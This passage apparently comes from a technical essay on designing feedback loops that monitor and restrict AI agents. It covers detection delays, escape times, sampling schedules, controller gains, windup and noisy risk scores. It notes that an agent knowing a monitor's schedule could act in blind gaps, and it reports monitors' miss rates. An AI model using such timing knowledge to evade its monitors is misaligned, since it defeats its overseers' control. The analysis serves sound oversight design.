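Here Δ is the time between readings, and α sets the tolerance for false alarms, which are rarer when α is smaller. D is the average amount of evidence from one reading once the violation has started, and log is the natural logarithm. The monitor adds up the evidence from successive readings and raises an alarm when the total reaches log(1/α), which takes about log(1/α)/D readings. The extra half interval accounts for the violation starting, on average, midway between two readings.

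For a single monitor whose readings have random error with standard deviation σ, a violation that shifts the readings by m gives D = m²/(2σ²), so doubling the shift quadruples the evidence in each reading. If several kinds of violation are possible, the designer should use the smallest D, since an adversary would choose the violation hardest to detect.

The table applies the condition to two examples from Nagaraj and Lee, and to the trading agent with much slower sampling. The numbers are illustrative.

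| | Trading agent | Trading agent, slow sampling | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between readings, Δ | 0.1 s | 30 s | 1 s |
| False-alarm setting, α | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Evidence per reading, D | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Expected detection delay | 3.5 s | about 1,050 s | about 46 s |
| Reaction delay | 0.05 s | 0.05 s | 0.5 s |
| Escape time | 20 s | 20 s | 100 s |
| Acts in time on average? | Yes | No | Yes |

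The trading agent's monitor needs about 35 readings to detect the violation, because each reading provides only weak evidence. Even one reading a second would be too slow, because the agent would reach its limit after 20 readings. Rearranging the condition gives a maximum sampling interval of about 0.57 seconds for the trading agent and 2.1 seconds for the coding agent.

Making false alarms rarer adds comparatively little delay. In the usual version of this test, α = 0.001 guarantees only that false alarms average no more than one per 1,000 readings. At ten readings a second, that could mean one every 100 seconds. Reducing α to one in a million extends the guaranteed average interval to almost 28 hours and only doubles the detection delay, to 7 seconds.

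The formula leaves out the time the monitor takes to process a reading, so a designer has to add it. Suppose the coding agent's monitor takes 1.8 seconds per reading. If it can process several readings in parallel, the total delay rises only from about 47 to 49 seconds. If it must finish one reading before taking the next, the sampling interval also becomes 1.8 seconds and the total delay rises to about 86 seconds, uncomfortably close to the escape time of 100 seconds.

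A violation must also last long enough for the monitor to detect it. Nagaraj and Lee assume that the coding agent's violations last 600 seconds on average. If they lasted only 20 seconds, most would end before the monitor had enough evidence, even though the loop meets the timing condition.

Nagaraj and Lee call their inequality a "Nyquist condition", by analogy with the rule that sampling a signal too slowly loses information. It is different from the Nyquist stability criterion, which engineers use to determine whether feedback will make a system unstable. The inequality only compares two durations, so a loop that satisfies it can still oscillate.

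### Three ways to cross the limit

Meeting the timing condition on average doesn't guarantee safety. Nagaraj and Lee divide the chance of crossing the limit during a period T into three parts:

chance of breach ≲ benign fluctuation + (chance of a violation × chance that it escapes) + chance of an irreversible event.

The symbol ≲ means "at most, approximately".

In a benign fluctuation, an agent that is behaving normally crosses the limit by chance. The probability of such a breach is roughly proportional to T × exp(−g²/(2s²)), where g is the margin, meaning the normal distance from the limit, and s is the standard deviation of normal behaviour. The monitor's speed does not affect this probability, but widening the margin from four standard deviations to five makes a chance breach about 90 times less likely.

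The middle part depends on how quickly the loop responds. If w is the combined detection and reaction delay, ν is the speed of the violation and b describes how much the risk fluctuates from moment to moment, the chance of escape is

q(w) = Φ((νw − g)/(b√w)) + exp(2νg/b²) × Φ((−νw − g)/(b√w)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Nagaraj and Lee give no value of b for the trading agent. With a hypothetical value of 0.2, the formula gives these results:

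| Combined delay | Share of the 20 s escape time | Chance of escape |
|---|---|---|
| 3.55 s | 18% | about 1 in 90,000 |
| 10 s | 50% | 8% |
| 15 s | 75% | 33% |
| 20 s | 100% | 59% |

A loop that takes 15 seconds satisfies the inequality with five seconds to spare, but a third of violations still reach the limit before it responds, because random fluctuations speed some of them up. The inequality is therefore only a minimum requirement. In this example, the designer would want the loop to respond within about a quarter of the escape time.

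The chance of at least one irreversible event in a time T is 1 − e^(−ΛT), where Λ is the average rate of such events. In the trading example they occur about once a week, which gives a 13 percent chance over a day. This far exceeds the chance that a violation escapes the fast loop, so making that loop faster would hardly reduce the total risk.

Nagaraj and Lee checked their formulas with computer simulations. The formula for the chance of escape was accurate to within 0.8 percentage points. The predicted slope of detection delay against alarm threshold was off by about 2 percent, and the predicted delay itself was off by about 14 percent. They attribute the larger error to the accumulated evidence overshooting the threshold, which the formula ignores. An error of that size wouldn't change the result for any column of the first table, but it could matter for a loop with a smaller margin.

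The simulations confirm the mathematics of a simplified model, in which two or three numbers describe the agent's risk and the noise follows a normal distribution. They don't show that real agents behave this way. The model also assumes that the controller removes the violation's entire effect once it acts. A real restriction may only slow the violation down, so the agent could still reach the limit later.

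### Arranging readings from several monitors

A designer with several monitors can shorten the longest gap between readings just by changing when each monitor takes them. Nagaraj and Lee compare schedules that use the same total number of readings. The longest gaps are as follows for N monitors that each take a reading every Δ seconds, with an example of five monitors that each take one every ten seconds for an hour.

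| Schedule | Longest blind gap | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous: all take readings together | Δ | 10 s |
| Staggered: they take turns at equal intervals | Δ/N | 2 s |
| Jittered: they take turns, with a random shift inside each slot | At most 2Δ/N | 4 s |
| Random: each takes readings at independent random times | About (Δ/N) × log(NT/Δ) | 15 s |

Random sampling has the longest gap between readings here, even though a reading comes every two seconds on average. The longest gap grows with the length of the run, to about 21 seconds over a day. It has no guaranteed maximum, although an adversary can't predict when it will occur.

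Staggered sampling has the shortest gap, but an agent that knew the schedule could act just after a reading. Nagaraj and Lee therefore recommend jittered sampling, which makes the exact times unpredictable and keeps the gap below a fixed maximum. At 40 actions a minute, the agent could take two or three actions in a four-second gap and six or seven in a ten-second gap.

Staggering the readings makes little difference to the average detection delay when each reading provides weak evidence, because the same amount of evidence arrives per minute either way. The shorter gaps help only with violations that all the monitors can detect. If only one of the five monitors checks which files the agent deletes, the gap for that kind of violation is still ten seconds. Staggering also does not help with an error that all the monitors share.

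### How much warning agents give

The escape times in these examples are assumed. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from recorded runs of AI agents. It marks the step where the risk first becomes visible, the step that breaks the policy, and the last step where an intervention still prevents the harm. The number of actions between the first visible sign of risk and the last chance to intervene is a practical measure of escape time.

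One study tested monitors on five safety benchmarks, with each monitor judging every action before it ran. When four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic served as monitors, they failed to intervene while harm was still preventable in 18 to 22 percent of unsafe runs, and they interrupted 11.5 to 25 percent of safe runs. The ShieldAgent monitor missed 4.7 percent of unsafe runs but interrupted 65 percent of safe ones.

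Gu and colleagues also trained their own monitors to intervene at the right time. For the smaller one, they report when the first intervention came in the unsafe runs:

| First intervention | Share of unsafe runs |
|---|---|
| Two or more actions before the last preventable step | 19.5% |
| One action before it | 29.4% |
| At the last preventable step | 29.7% |
| Too late or never | 21.3% |

These figures depend on the agent waiting for the monitor's verdict. If the monitor ran alongside the agent instead, and its restriction took effect one action late, the interventions at the last preventable step would fail. The share of unsafe runs that the loop didn't stop in time would then rise from 21 to 51 percent. With a delay of two actions, which is three seconds at 40 actions a minute, it would be 80 percent.

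This calculation may be too pessimistic about other monitors, because the training penalised interventions that came before the risk was visible. A monitor with a lower threshold would give more warning but also interrupt more harmless work. Even so, the results strongly support checking dangerous actions before they run. The agent then has to wait for each check, but it can no longer do damage while the monitor is reacting.

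### Treating old information as a risk

Holding an action until a check is complete introduces another problem, because the information behind the decision gets older during the wait. The wireless executor that Liu and colleagues designed treats old information as a risk in its own right. It scores each proposed change as

risk = 0.3 × action risk + 0.3 × staleness + 0.2 × conflict + 0.2 × contention.

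Action risk is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, depending on the type of change. Staleness is the age of the planner's information divided by the maximum permitted age, and never exceeds 1. The maximum age is 30 seconds for energy-saving changes and 10 seconds for changes that protect guaranteed service levels. Conflict reflects competing changes to the same equipment, and contention is how heavily that equipment is used.

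For example, a proposal to put a mobile network cell to sleep has an action risk of 0.5. With no conflict, a contention of 0.4 and fresh information, its score is 0.23. The executor can approve energy-saving changes on local information if they score no more than 0.30 and pass its other checks. The score reaches 0.30 when the information is seven seconds old, after which the executor must seek more evidence. Once the information is more than 30 seconds old, the executor rejects the proposal.

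Even a recent approval can become invalid, because another program may change the network a second after the executor checks it. Each approval therefore applies to a particular version of the configuration, and the system compares versions again immediately before it releases the command. Liu and colleagues tested this on a software emulation of a radio network. In 13 valid trials, they made the expected version out of date before release, and the system refused the command every time. In the control trials, it applied all 13 commands.

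A refusal prevents a mistaken change but leaves the task unfinished. In a separate emulation with a scripted controller, 77.3 percent of data transfers arrived on time when the controller waited for the next scheduled decision after a refusal. When it recalculated and sent the command again immediately, 89.9 percent arrived on time, but it sent about 6 percent more commands.

The evidence for the risk score itself is weaker. Liu and colleagues chose its weights by hand. When they replayed recorded requests with random weights and varied thresholds, the median rate of unsafe approvals was 0.7 percent and the 95th percentile was 2.4 percent. The exact weight on staleness may therefore not matter much. In a simulation of energy saving, a simpler executor that refused changes when the current load was too high scored better on energy at a similar level of risk.

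The principle would still be useful in the coding agent's loop. If the monitor falls behind, a controller that ignores the age of its readings will keep using the last score, which may date from before the violation began. Raising the risk estimate as the score ages would tighten the limit gradually, and setting a maximum age for scores would ensure that the agent eventually stops if the monitor fails.

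### Actions that leave no time to react

Some harmful actions, such as executing a trade, sending an email or wiring money, are over as soon as they begin, so the loop has no time to respond. Nagaraj and Lee therefore conclude that a running loop can't lower the chance of an irreversible event, no matter how many monitors it has or how often they take readings.

According to this argument, the designer has to act before the agent starts work. One option is to block the action, for example by withholding production credentials or making the file system read-only.

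The other option is to add a delay between the agent's request and the moment its action can no longer be undone. Nagaraj and Lee mention settlement delays, confirmation steps and staged commits, in which a change stays provisional until a later step makes it final. The added delay has to be longer than the total time the loop takes to detect a problem and react. If outgoing payments waited for 60 seconds, a loop that needed 47 seconds to detect and cancel a suspicious payment would have 13 seconds to spare on average. If a person had to review the payment, the wait would have to cover that person's slowest likely response.

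Nagaraj and Lee's conclusion rests on the assumption that the controller doesn't affect how often irreversible events occur, but a throttle does. Suppose an agent starts to misbehave, and from then on one action in every thousand is irreversible. The loop needs 47 seconds to respond, during which the agent takes about 31 actions. The chance of at least one irreversible action in the first hour then depends heavily on the response:

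| Response after 47 seconds | Actions in the hour | Chance of an irreversible action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,400 | 91% |
| Cut from 40 to 10 actions a minute | about 620 | 46% |
| Stop the agent | about 31 | 3% |

The loop achieves this reduction by detecting the misbehaviour, which usually begins before the first irreversible action. Nagaraj and Lee also consider a version of their model where irreversible events become more frequent during a violation. The result holds in that version only because they assume that the controller can't end the violation. Their simulation doesn't test this assumption, since it generates the irreversible events independently of the controller.

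However, their argument does hold for the 3 percent that remains. No response can remove the risk that builds up before the loop acts, and if the irreversible action is itself the first sign of trouble, the loop can't prevent it at all. If each action has a probability p of being irreversible and the agent takes n actions before the restriction takes effect, the chance of at least one irreversible action is

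1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A designer can use this formula to decide whether monitoring is enough. With a delay of 31 actions, keeping the chance below 0.1 percent requires that fewer than about one action in 31,000 be irreversible. Halving the delay would allow about twice that rate. If the agent's rate is one in a thousand, the loop would have to respond within a single action, so the designer would need to remove the irreversible actions, delay them or check each one before it runs.

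## Setting the strength of the response

A loop that acts before the escape time runs out can still fail by acting too strongly. Every reading is a little old by the time the controller uses it. If the controller has changed the limit since that reading was taken, it will correct part of the same problem twice and push the score past the set point. Longer delays therefore require a gentler response.

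### How a correct reading causes oscillation

The coding agent's integral rule shows how this happens. Each minute, the rule subtracts a quarter of the excess score from the action limit. While the agent does only risky work, each action per minute adds two points to the score, so one correction removes half of the excess. That fraction is the loop gain, K, which is the controller's gain of 0.25 multiplied by the score's response of 2. If x(k) is the excess in minute k and readings arrive d minutes late, then

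x(k+1) = x(k) − K·x(k−d).

The table shows what happens when each reading arrives one minute late. At the start, the score has been at 36, which is 16 points too high, for two minutes.

| Minute | Excess, K = 0.25 | Excess, K = 0.5 | Excess, K = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | −16 |
| 3 | 5 | −4 | −16 |
| 4 | 3 | −4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.75 | −2 | 16 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
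| 7 | 0.56 | 1 | 0 |

With K = 1, the score is on target in minute 1. But the controller is still responding to the 16-point excess from minute 0, so it cuts the limit again and drives the score down to 4. It then overcorrects in the other direction. The score swings between 4 and 36 in a six-minute cycle for as long as the work lasts, even though every reading is correct. A loop gain of 0.5 overshoots by 4 points and recovers, and a loop gain of 0.25 doesn't overshoot.

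### Two limits on the gain

To find where the behaviour changes, try a solution in which the excess grows or shrinks by the same factor z each minute. Putting this into the equation gives

z^(d+1) − z^d + K = 0.

The loop is stable if every z that solves this equation has a size below 1, including the complex solutions, which represent oscillations. At the edge of stability, z has a size of exactly 1 and represents a steady swing that advances by some angle θ each minute. The equation then requires θ = π/(2d+1) and K = 2 sin(θ/2), so the loop is stable only if

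K < 2 sin(π/(2(2d+1))).

The limit for avoiding oscillation comes from writing the same equation as K = z^d × (1 − z). An excess that dies away without changing sign needs a solution z between 0 and 1. The right-hand side is largest when z = d/(d+1), where it equals

d^d/(d+1)^(d+1).

If K is any larger, no such solution exists and the score keeps crossing the set point. *Iterative oscillation tests for difference equations with several non-monotone arguments* (Braverman, Chatzarakis and Stavroulakis, 2016) covers the case where d = 1 and K = 0.25, exactly at this limit. In that case z = 1/2, so the excess eventually falls by about half each minute, as it does in the first column of the table above.

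| Delay d, in steps | Stability limit on K | No-oscillation limit on K | Length of one swing at the stability limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 6 steps |
| 2 | 0.618 | 0.148 | 10 steps |
| 5 | 0.285 | 0.067 | 22 steps |
| 10 | 0.149 | 0.035 | 42 steps |

The stability limit is about four times the no-oscillation limit in every row. If a designer sets the response at the no-oscillation limit, the loop becomes unstable only if the score responds about four times as strongly as the designer estimated.

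The last column helps explain the instability. An integral controller builds up its correction over time, so the correction lags the score by a quarter of a swing. At the stability limit, the late readings add another quarter. The correction is then half a swing behind and pushes the score further in the direction it is already moving, which turns negative feedback into positive feedback.

The rule with K = 0.5, which worked well without a delay, deteriorates quickly when one is added. With a two-minute delay it is still stable, but each swing takes about 11 minutes and is half the size of the one before. A five-minute delay makes it unstable. If the agent then starts its risky work at the full 40 actions a minute, it continues at that pace for six minutes, and the limit reaches zero two minutes later. From then on the limit swings between 0 and about 33 every 18 minutes. It averages about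 14 actions a minute, above the 10 at which the score would match the set point, because it can't go below zero to compensate for the time it spends too high.

These stability limits apply when the controller adds up past readings, or when the monitor does so and the controller responds in proportion to the total. The first section's proportional rule has a different stability limit. If the score depends only on the current limit, the rule is stable for any delay as long as K is below 1, but a longer delay makes its swings last longer.

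Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) prove the same stability limit in *PipeMare* for a method of training neural networks in which each update uses information several steps old. In their simulation of the simple equation with random noise, a gain of 0.2 and a delay of ten steps soon diverged, as the limit of 0.149 predicts. The prediction also held for a 12-dimensional regression problem, where the largest workable gain fell in inverse proportion to the delay. ResNet50, a much larger image-recognition network, diverged with delay under a training schedule that worked well without it. These results come from training, not oversight, but they show that the formula can be useful beyond the one-variable case.

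Lawson and Braverman (2022) quote an equivalent limit in *Optimality and Sustainability of Delayed Impulsive Harvesting*, a theoretical study of fishing and hunting quotas. As printed, that limit allows K to approach 2 when d = 1, but the trace above shows that a loop gain of 1 already oscillates forever. In their model, basing quotas on old population counts doesn't change the best possible yield, but it can make that yield unsustainable. It can even wipe out the population in a single harvest. Designers therefore need to choose the right set point and also make sure the loop can hold it.

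### Loops that adjust continuously

If a controller adjusts the limit continuously, its loop gain is a rate, such as the fraction of the excess that it removes per minute. The two limits become

gain × delay < π/2 (about 1.57) for stability,

gain × delay ≤ 1/e (about 0.37) for no overshoot.

For example, a loop with a total delay of 47 seconds avoids overshoot if it removes no more than 47 percent of the excess per minute, and becomes unstable at about 200 percent per minute. The continuous stability formula is also almost correct for a controller that works in steps, if the designer adds half a step to the delay.

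When a score fades by itself at a rate μ, the stability limit rises but the no-oscillation limit is divided by e^(μ × delay), according to the mathematical paper *The strong unstable manifold and periodic solutions in differential delay equations* (2024). Because the score has faded since it was read, an old reading overstates the remaining excess, and the controller overcorrects more easily. With a three-minute delay, the no-oscillation limit is 0.12 per minute for a score that doesn't fade and 0.05 per minute for one that fades with a half-life of 150 seconds, as in the monitor Modgil studied.

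### On/off control

The gain limits don't apply to an on/off controller. With a delay, it always cycles between restricting the system and releasing it if the restriction lowers risk and lifting it lets risk rise again. Suppose risk rises by 2 units a minute when the system is unrestricted and falls by 4 when it is restricted, and both the restriction and its removal take effect three minutes late.

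Risk crosses the threshold and rises for another 3 minutes, so it peaks 6 units above the threshold. It then takes 1.5 minutes to fall back to the threshold, but the restriction stays on for 3 more minutes, so risk drops to 12 units below it. Risk takes 6 minutes to climb back, so the full cycle lasts 13.5 minutes.

A hysteresis band of 10 units would lift the restriction only after risk has fallen 10 units below the threshold:

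| | No band | 10-unit band |
|---|---|---|
| Peak above the threshold | 6 units | 6 units |
| Lowest point below the threshold | 12 units | 22 units |
| Length of one cycle | 13.5 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Share of time with the restriction on | 33% | 33% |
| Share of time with risk above the threshold | 33% | 21% |

For a rise rate a, a fall rate b, a delay D and a band of width h, the general formulas are

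peak = a × D,

cycle = D × (a + b)²/(ab) + h × (a + b)/(ab).

The band doesn't appear in the formula for the peak because it only affects when the restriction lifts. It makes the controller switch less often, which is useful if each switch interrupts work. The noise in the readings determines how wide the band needs to be. To lower the peak, the designer can shorten the delay before the restriction, slow the rise in risk, or trigger the restriction 6 units earlier, which keeps the peak at the original threshold.

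### Windup

An integral controller has another weakness, which appears when the limit can't move any further. Suppose the controller stores the sum of all past excesses and calculates

limit = 40 − 0.25 × sum, never above 40 or below 0.

During a quiet eight-hour night, the score stays at 10, so the excess is −10 every minute and the sum falls to −4,800. The limit stays at 40 because it can't go higher. In the morning the agent starts risky work and the score jumps to 80. The sum now rises by 60 a minute, so it takes 80 minutes to return to zero. The limit begins to fall only then, after the agent has taken 3,200 risky actions at full speed.

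This is integral windup, which can also prolong a restriction. If a faulty log keeps the score at 50 for half an hour whatever the agent does, the sum reaches 900. The limit is zero whenever the sum is 160 or more, so the agent is still blocked when the fault ends. Because it is idle, it then scores zero and the sum falls by 20 a minute, which keeps it blocked for another 37 minutes.

Anti-windup stops the sum from growing once the limit has reached its maximum or minimum. With it, the limit in the first case would start to fall after the first risky minute, and the limit in the second would start to rise one minute after the fault ended. The coding agent's original integral rule already does this, because it adjusts the limit itself every minute and doesn't store a separate sum.

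Anti-windup adds little overhead, but the controller has to use the limit actually in force. If a person or another program holds the limit lower than the controller requested, its sum of past errors can keep growing unnoticed. Hardware can cause the same mismatch. When Cerf and colleagues set power caps on processors, the measured power never matched the requested cap, and the error grew at higher caps.

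The rule that Overman and Bayati tested on language models could have a similar problem if its conservatism can fall without limit. With a target of 0.1, 900 safe actions lower the conservatism by 90 steps, and it would take 100 full violations to restore it. The average would still be on target, at 100 violations in 1,000 actions. An AI system with access to anything important therefore needs a minimum level of conservatism.

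### Remedies for delay and their costs

The simplest remedy for delayed readings is to lower the loop gain, K, but this slows the loop. With a five-minute delay and K at 0.067, the highest value that avoids oscillation, the controller needs about 20 minutes to remove 90% of an excess after it first appears in the readings. With no delay and K at 0.5, it needs four minutes.

A rate limit caps how far the controller can move the capability limit in one step. It prevents a single extreme reading from shutting the system down, but it also slows the response to a real emergency. It works best when it applies only to relaxation, so that the controller can still tighten quickly. Applied in both directions, it can make oscillation worse, because the capability limit then falls even further behind the controller's target.

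Feedforward responds to a known cause before the score changes. For example, the controller could lower the coding agent's limit as soon as a task requires production credentials. Since this response doesn't depend on the score, it can't cause the feedback loop to oscillate. But it also restricts harmless tasks that meet the same condition, and it doesn't respond to causes the designer didn't foresee.

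The Smith predictor, which O. J. M. Smith invented in 1957, tries to remove the delay by calculation. The controller keeps a list of the changes it has made that are too recent to show up in the readings. A model of the system estimates their effect, and the controller adds that estimate to the latest reading:

estimated excess now = excess d minutes ago + predicted effect of the changes since then.

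Suppose the readings are five minutes old and show an excess of 60 points. The controller lowers the limit by 15, which the model predicts will remove 30 points. A minute later the readings still show 60, but the controller subtracts the predicted 30 and makes a smaller cut based on the remaining 30. If the model is perfect, the loop behaves as if the readings had no delay, and K = 0.5 is safe again.

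The table compares this design with the low-gain loop when the expected delay is five minutes. The figures are calculated from the equations for the two loops.

| | Low gain, K = 0.067 | Smith predictor, K = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to remove nine tenths of the excess | 20 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Becomes unstable if the score responds more strongly than expected by a factor of | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| Longest real delay, in whole minutes, at which swings still die away | 22 minutes | 6 minutes |

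If the real delay is seven minutes, the Smith predictor's model is wrong by two minutes and the score swings indefinitely. The predictor is therefore worth using only if the designer knows both the delay and the response well and can tell when either changes.

### RED and the difficulty of tuning

Internet routers are a well-documented example of these trade-offs. A router stores waiting packets in a queue, and random early detection (RED) discards a growing share of arriving packets as the average queue gets longer. TCP senders slow down when they detect the losses. The delay is the round-trip time, which is how long it takes a packet to reach the receiver and its acknowledgement to return.

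The older method, called tail drop, discards packets only when the queue is full. In *A Control Theoretic Analysis of RED*, Hollot, Misra and colleagues (2001) describe tail drop as on/off control, which is known to cause oscillations, and explain that RED's designers introduced RED to stabilise them. But RED also oscillated at its default settings. Hollot and colleagues derived better settings from a mathematical model of TCP and tested them in a simulated network with 60 long file transfers, 180 web sessions and a link of 15 megabits a second.

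| Settings and conditions | Result |
|---|---|
| Default settings | The queue oscillates and often empties, which wastes capacity |
| Settings from the model | The queue settles after about 80 seconds |
| Stronger response | The queue settles after about 60 seconds but then fluctuates more |
| Settings from the model, a quarter of round trips twice as long | Stable |
| Settings from the model, all round trips twice as long | Large oscillations |
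| Settings from the model, 8 long transfers instead of 60 | Some oscillation, but relatively stable |

Hollot and colleagues conclude that "stable designs are also slow designs". Their worked example takes about 20 seconds to respond, more than fifty round trips. Even so, doubling every round-trip time destabilised the loop, and they note that it seemed to tolerate slightly less extra delay than the model had predicted.

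Improving the network can have the same effect. In *Linear Stability of TCP/RED and a Scalable Control*, Low, Paganini and colleagues (2003) found that TCP with RED becomes unstable when delay increases and, more surprisingly, when link capacity increases. A loop that was stable when engineers tuned it can therefore start to oscillate after an upgrade.

A formula for stable settings did not make RED succeed. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, recommended RED as the default for routers in 1998 but withdrew the recommendation in *IETF Recommendations Regarding Active Queue Management* (Baker and Fairhurst, 2015). Baker and Fairhurst report that RED works with appropriate settings, but its use remained limited because those settings were difficult to predict as conditions changed. They call for methods that tune themselves in common situations.

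### Autoscalers and a storage controller

Cloud autoscalers face a similar problem. They add copies of a program when demand rises and remove them when it falls, but a new copy takes time to start. Qu, Calheiros and Buyya (2016), in *Auto-scaling Web Applications in Clouds*, define scaling oscillation as frequent opposite actions within a short period, and say that it wastes resources and causes more breaches of service targets. They warn that measuring too often is likely to cause it. Frequent measurement gives the controller more chances to respond again before its last action has had any effect. The warning is consistent with the advice to shorten delays, because measuring more often doesn't make a new copy start sooner.

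The autoscaler in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on clusters of servers, checks the load every 15 seconds by default, according to Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*. *An SLO Driven and Cost-Aware Autoscaling Framework for Kubernetes* (2025) notes that the autoscaler's behaviour is sensitive to the measurement interval, the delay in the loop and the stabilisation window, a waiting period before it acts on a change. According to the Kubernetes design proposal *KEP-853*, an operator can reduce oscillation by limiting the autoscaler to one new copy of a program every five minutes, making it wait before it removes copies, or stopping it from removing any.

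The benefit of such measures can be large. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration*, simulated an autoscaler trained by reinforcement learning with readings that arrived ten seconds late. The autoscaler beat a plain threshold rule by 965 units of cost, but beat a Kubernetes-style rule by only 23. The Kubernetes-style rule ignored deviations of less than 10 percent and waited 300 seconds before removing copies. The test shows that a simple rule with some protection against oscillation can be nearly as good as a learned controller when readings are late, though it doesn't show how much each feature contributed. Anyone who proposes a learned controller for AI risk should compare it with a rule of this kind, because a plain threshold is too easy to beat.

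Caution can also make performance worse. In tests on Kubernetes, *ScaleBench* (2026) compared an autoscaler that added copies aggressively with a more conservative one. With the aggressive setting, 1.00 percent of requests took longer than 500 milliseconds, compared with 4.71 percent with the conservative setting. The names of the settings, HPA-50 and HPA-80, suggest that they differed in their target for processor use rather than in gain. If so, the aggressive setting did better because it kept more capacity in reserve. An AI loop can likewise leave room for overshoot by keeping its set point well below the safety limit.

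In *Mitigating Shared Storage Congestion Using Control Theory*, Collignon, Halitim and colleagues (2025) connected 16 computers to one storage server and had them all write large files at once. Every 300 milliseconds, a controller measured how many requests were waiting for the disk and adjusted the network bandwidth of all 16 computers. The controller used only the proportional and integral terms of a PID controller, so it had two gains to set.

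To choose these gains, the researchers first varied the limit and fitted a simple model of how the queue responded, as engineers had done for the IBM mail server. They then calculated the gains that should bring the queue to its target within 1.4 seconds with an overshoot of 2 percent.

The readings were very noisy, but the queue stayed close to its target on average. With a target of 80 waiting requests, the average job finished 20 percent sooner than without control. With a target of 70, the slowest job's time fell by 35 percent. Much smaller gains made the system slow and inaccurate, while with other settings it reached its targets but with a lot of noise. Averaging several readings made the control smoother but added delay and sometimes caused slower oscillations.

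These results come from five runs per setting on one type of workload. Collignon and colleagues found the best targets by trial and error, and their model fitted poorly in some conditions. They would also have to repeat the measurements for new hardware.

### What carries over to AI

The calculations for delay, on/off cycling and windup apply to an AI monitor's risk score as well as to a queue length, provided that the score responds to the limit roughly as the equations assume. But designers of AI monitors lack a reliable model of how changing a limit changes the risk. Without one, they can't calculate K or use a Smith predictor, which needs such a model to make its predictions.

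Cerf and colleagues built their model of processor power from at least 68 runs on each of three computer clusters. It explained 83 to 95 percent of the variation in a benchmark's speed. Each cluster needed its own model because the fitted response was three times as strong on one as on another. Within each cluster, though, the response was regular enough to measure once and reuse.

An AI agent's response can change from one task to the next. In the coding agent's loop, a risky action counts for two points. If each risky action in a new task counts for ten, K becomes five times larger, even though the controller's settings are the same. That exceeds the safety factor of four that the no-oscillation limit provides. The agent may also adapt to the restriction, which would change K again.

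A designer can nevertheless set a cautious gain without a full model:

1. Measure the loop's total delay, and use one of the slowest cases instead of the average.
2. Vary the action limit while the agent does different kinds of risky work in an isolated environment, and record the strongest response of the score.
3. Divide the no-oscillation limit by that response to get the controller's gain.

Suppose the delay is two minutes and the strongest response is six points for each action per minute. The controller's gain is then 0.148/6, or about 0.025. On ordinary risky work, where the response is two points, the loop gain is only 0.05, so the controller takes about 40 minutes to remove 90% of an excess.

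Few dangerous situations would allow that much time. Raising the gain would speed up the response but leave no protection against a stronger response than the designer measured. A better design lets the slow controller make routine adjustments and adds a separate emergency threshold that stops the agent at once. If only a person can lift the emergency stop, it can't oscillate, because oscillation requires the loop to relax the restriction as well as impose it.

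## Handling noisy risk signals

The calculations for choosing a gain assumed that every reading was correct. Real risk scores contain errors, and a controller responds to an error as it would to a real change in risk. An emergency threshold that stops the agent after one high score is especially vulnerable, because that score may be an error.

### Four kinds of error

Random error changes from one reading to the next and averages out to zero. Suppose it has a standard deviation of σ, and the coding agent's integral rule removes a fraction K of the excess each minute. The rule turns the noise into real changes in the agent's pace. With no delay, the true score, meaning the one a perfect monitor would report, then fluctuates with a standard deviation of

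σ × √(K/(2 − K)).

The fluctuation is 58 percent of σ when K is 0.5 and a third of σ when K is 0.2. Delay amplifies it. If readings arrive one minute late, the fluctuation rises to 77 percent of σ at K = 0.5 and to 2.4 times σ at K = 0.9. The delayed loop with K = 0.9 is stable, but an operator could easily mistake its swings for instability.

Bias pushes readings in one direction, and feedback can't correct it. If the monitor misses one risky action in three, the integral rule still brings the reading to 20, but the agent then takes 15 risky actions a minute instead of 10. The difference would not show up in the loop's own records.

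Calibration drift is a bias that develops over time, usually because the agent, its tasks or its users change while the monitor stays the same. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes this problem in deployed safety classifiers, whose accuracy varies as traffic shifts. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) measured the effect on a monitor that learns what an agent's healthy runs look like and raises an alarm when a run departs from them. The monitor was calibrated on an agent using Qwen 2.5 7B, then applied to an agent doing matching tasks with Llama 3.1 8B. It raised false alarms on 75 percent of the second agent's healthy runs and was no better than chance at telling failed runs from healthy ones. Recalibrating on the second agent's runs largely solved the problem.

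This matters for loops that switch models, because moving a user to a weaker model leaves the monitor reading the output of a model it may never have been calibrated on. The resulting false alarms could keep the restriction in place. Dubey also moved the monitor from Qwen 2.5 7B to the smaller 3B version, and its performance again fell to chance, although recalibration helped little in that case. A designer should therefore calibrate the monitor separately for every fallback model.

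Software can detect drift, but it makes errors. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports tests on four classifiers, in which the detector raised an alarm after 91.5 percent of real shifts and on 5.6 percent of comparison streams with no shift. A drift alarm is a reason to recalibrate the monitor, but it is only weak evidence about whether the agent has become more dangerous.

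The effect of a missing reading depends on what the software puts in its place. If it records a zero, the integral rule responds as if there were no risk and adds five actions a minute to the limit, which raises it from 10 to 40 in six minutes. If it repeats a high score, the controller keeps lowering the limit even though the risk may have fallen. The controller can freeze the limit during a short gap, but in a longer one it should treat the last score like any other ageing score.

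### False alarms when harm is rare

Suppose a monitor checks a million sessions, of which one in 10,000 is harmful. It detects 99 percent of the harmful sessions and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the harmless ones. It therefore produces 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only about one alarm in 102 is correct. In general, if a share p of sessions is harmful, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

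pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

If the alarms go to an analyst, the false ones waste the analyst's time. If every alarm reduces capability, the false ones interrupt 9,999 harmless sessions, and restricting each for 15 minutes adds up to about 2,500 hours. Raising the detection rate to 100 percent would catch one more harmful session. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 percent would leave about 100 false alarms, and about half of all alarms would then be correct.

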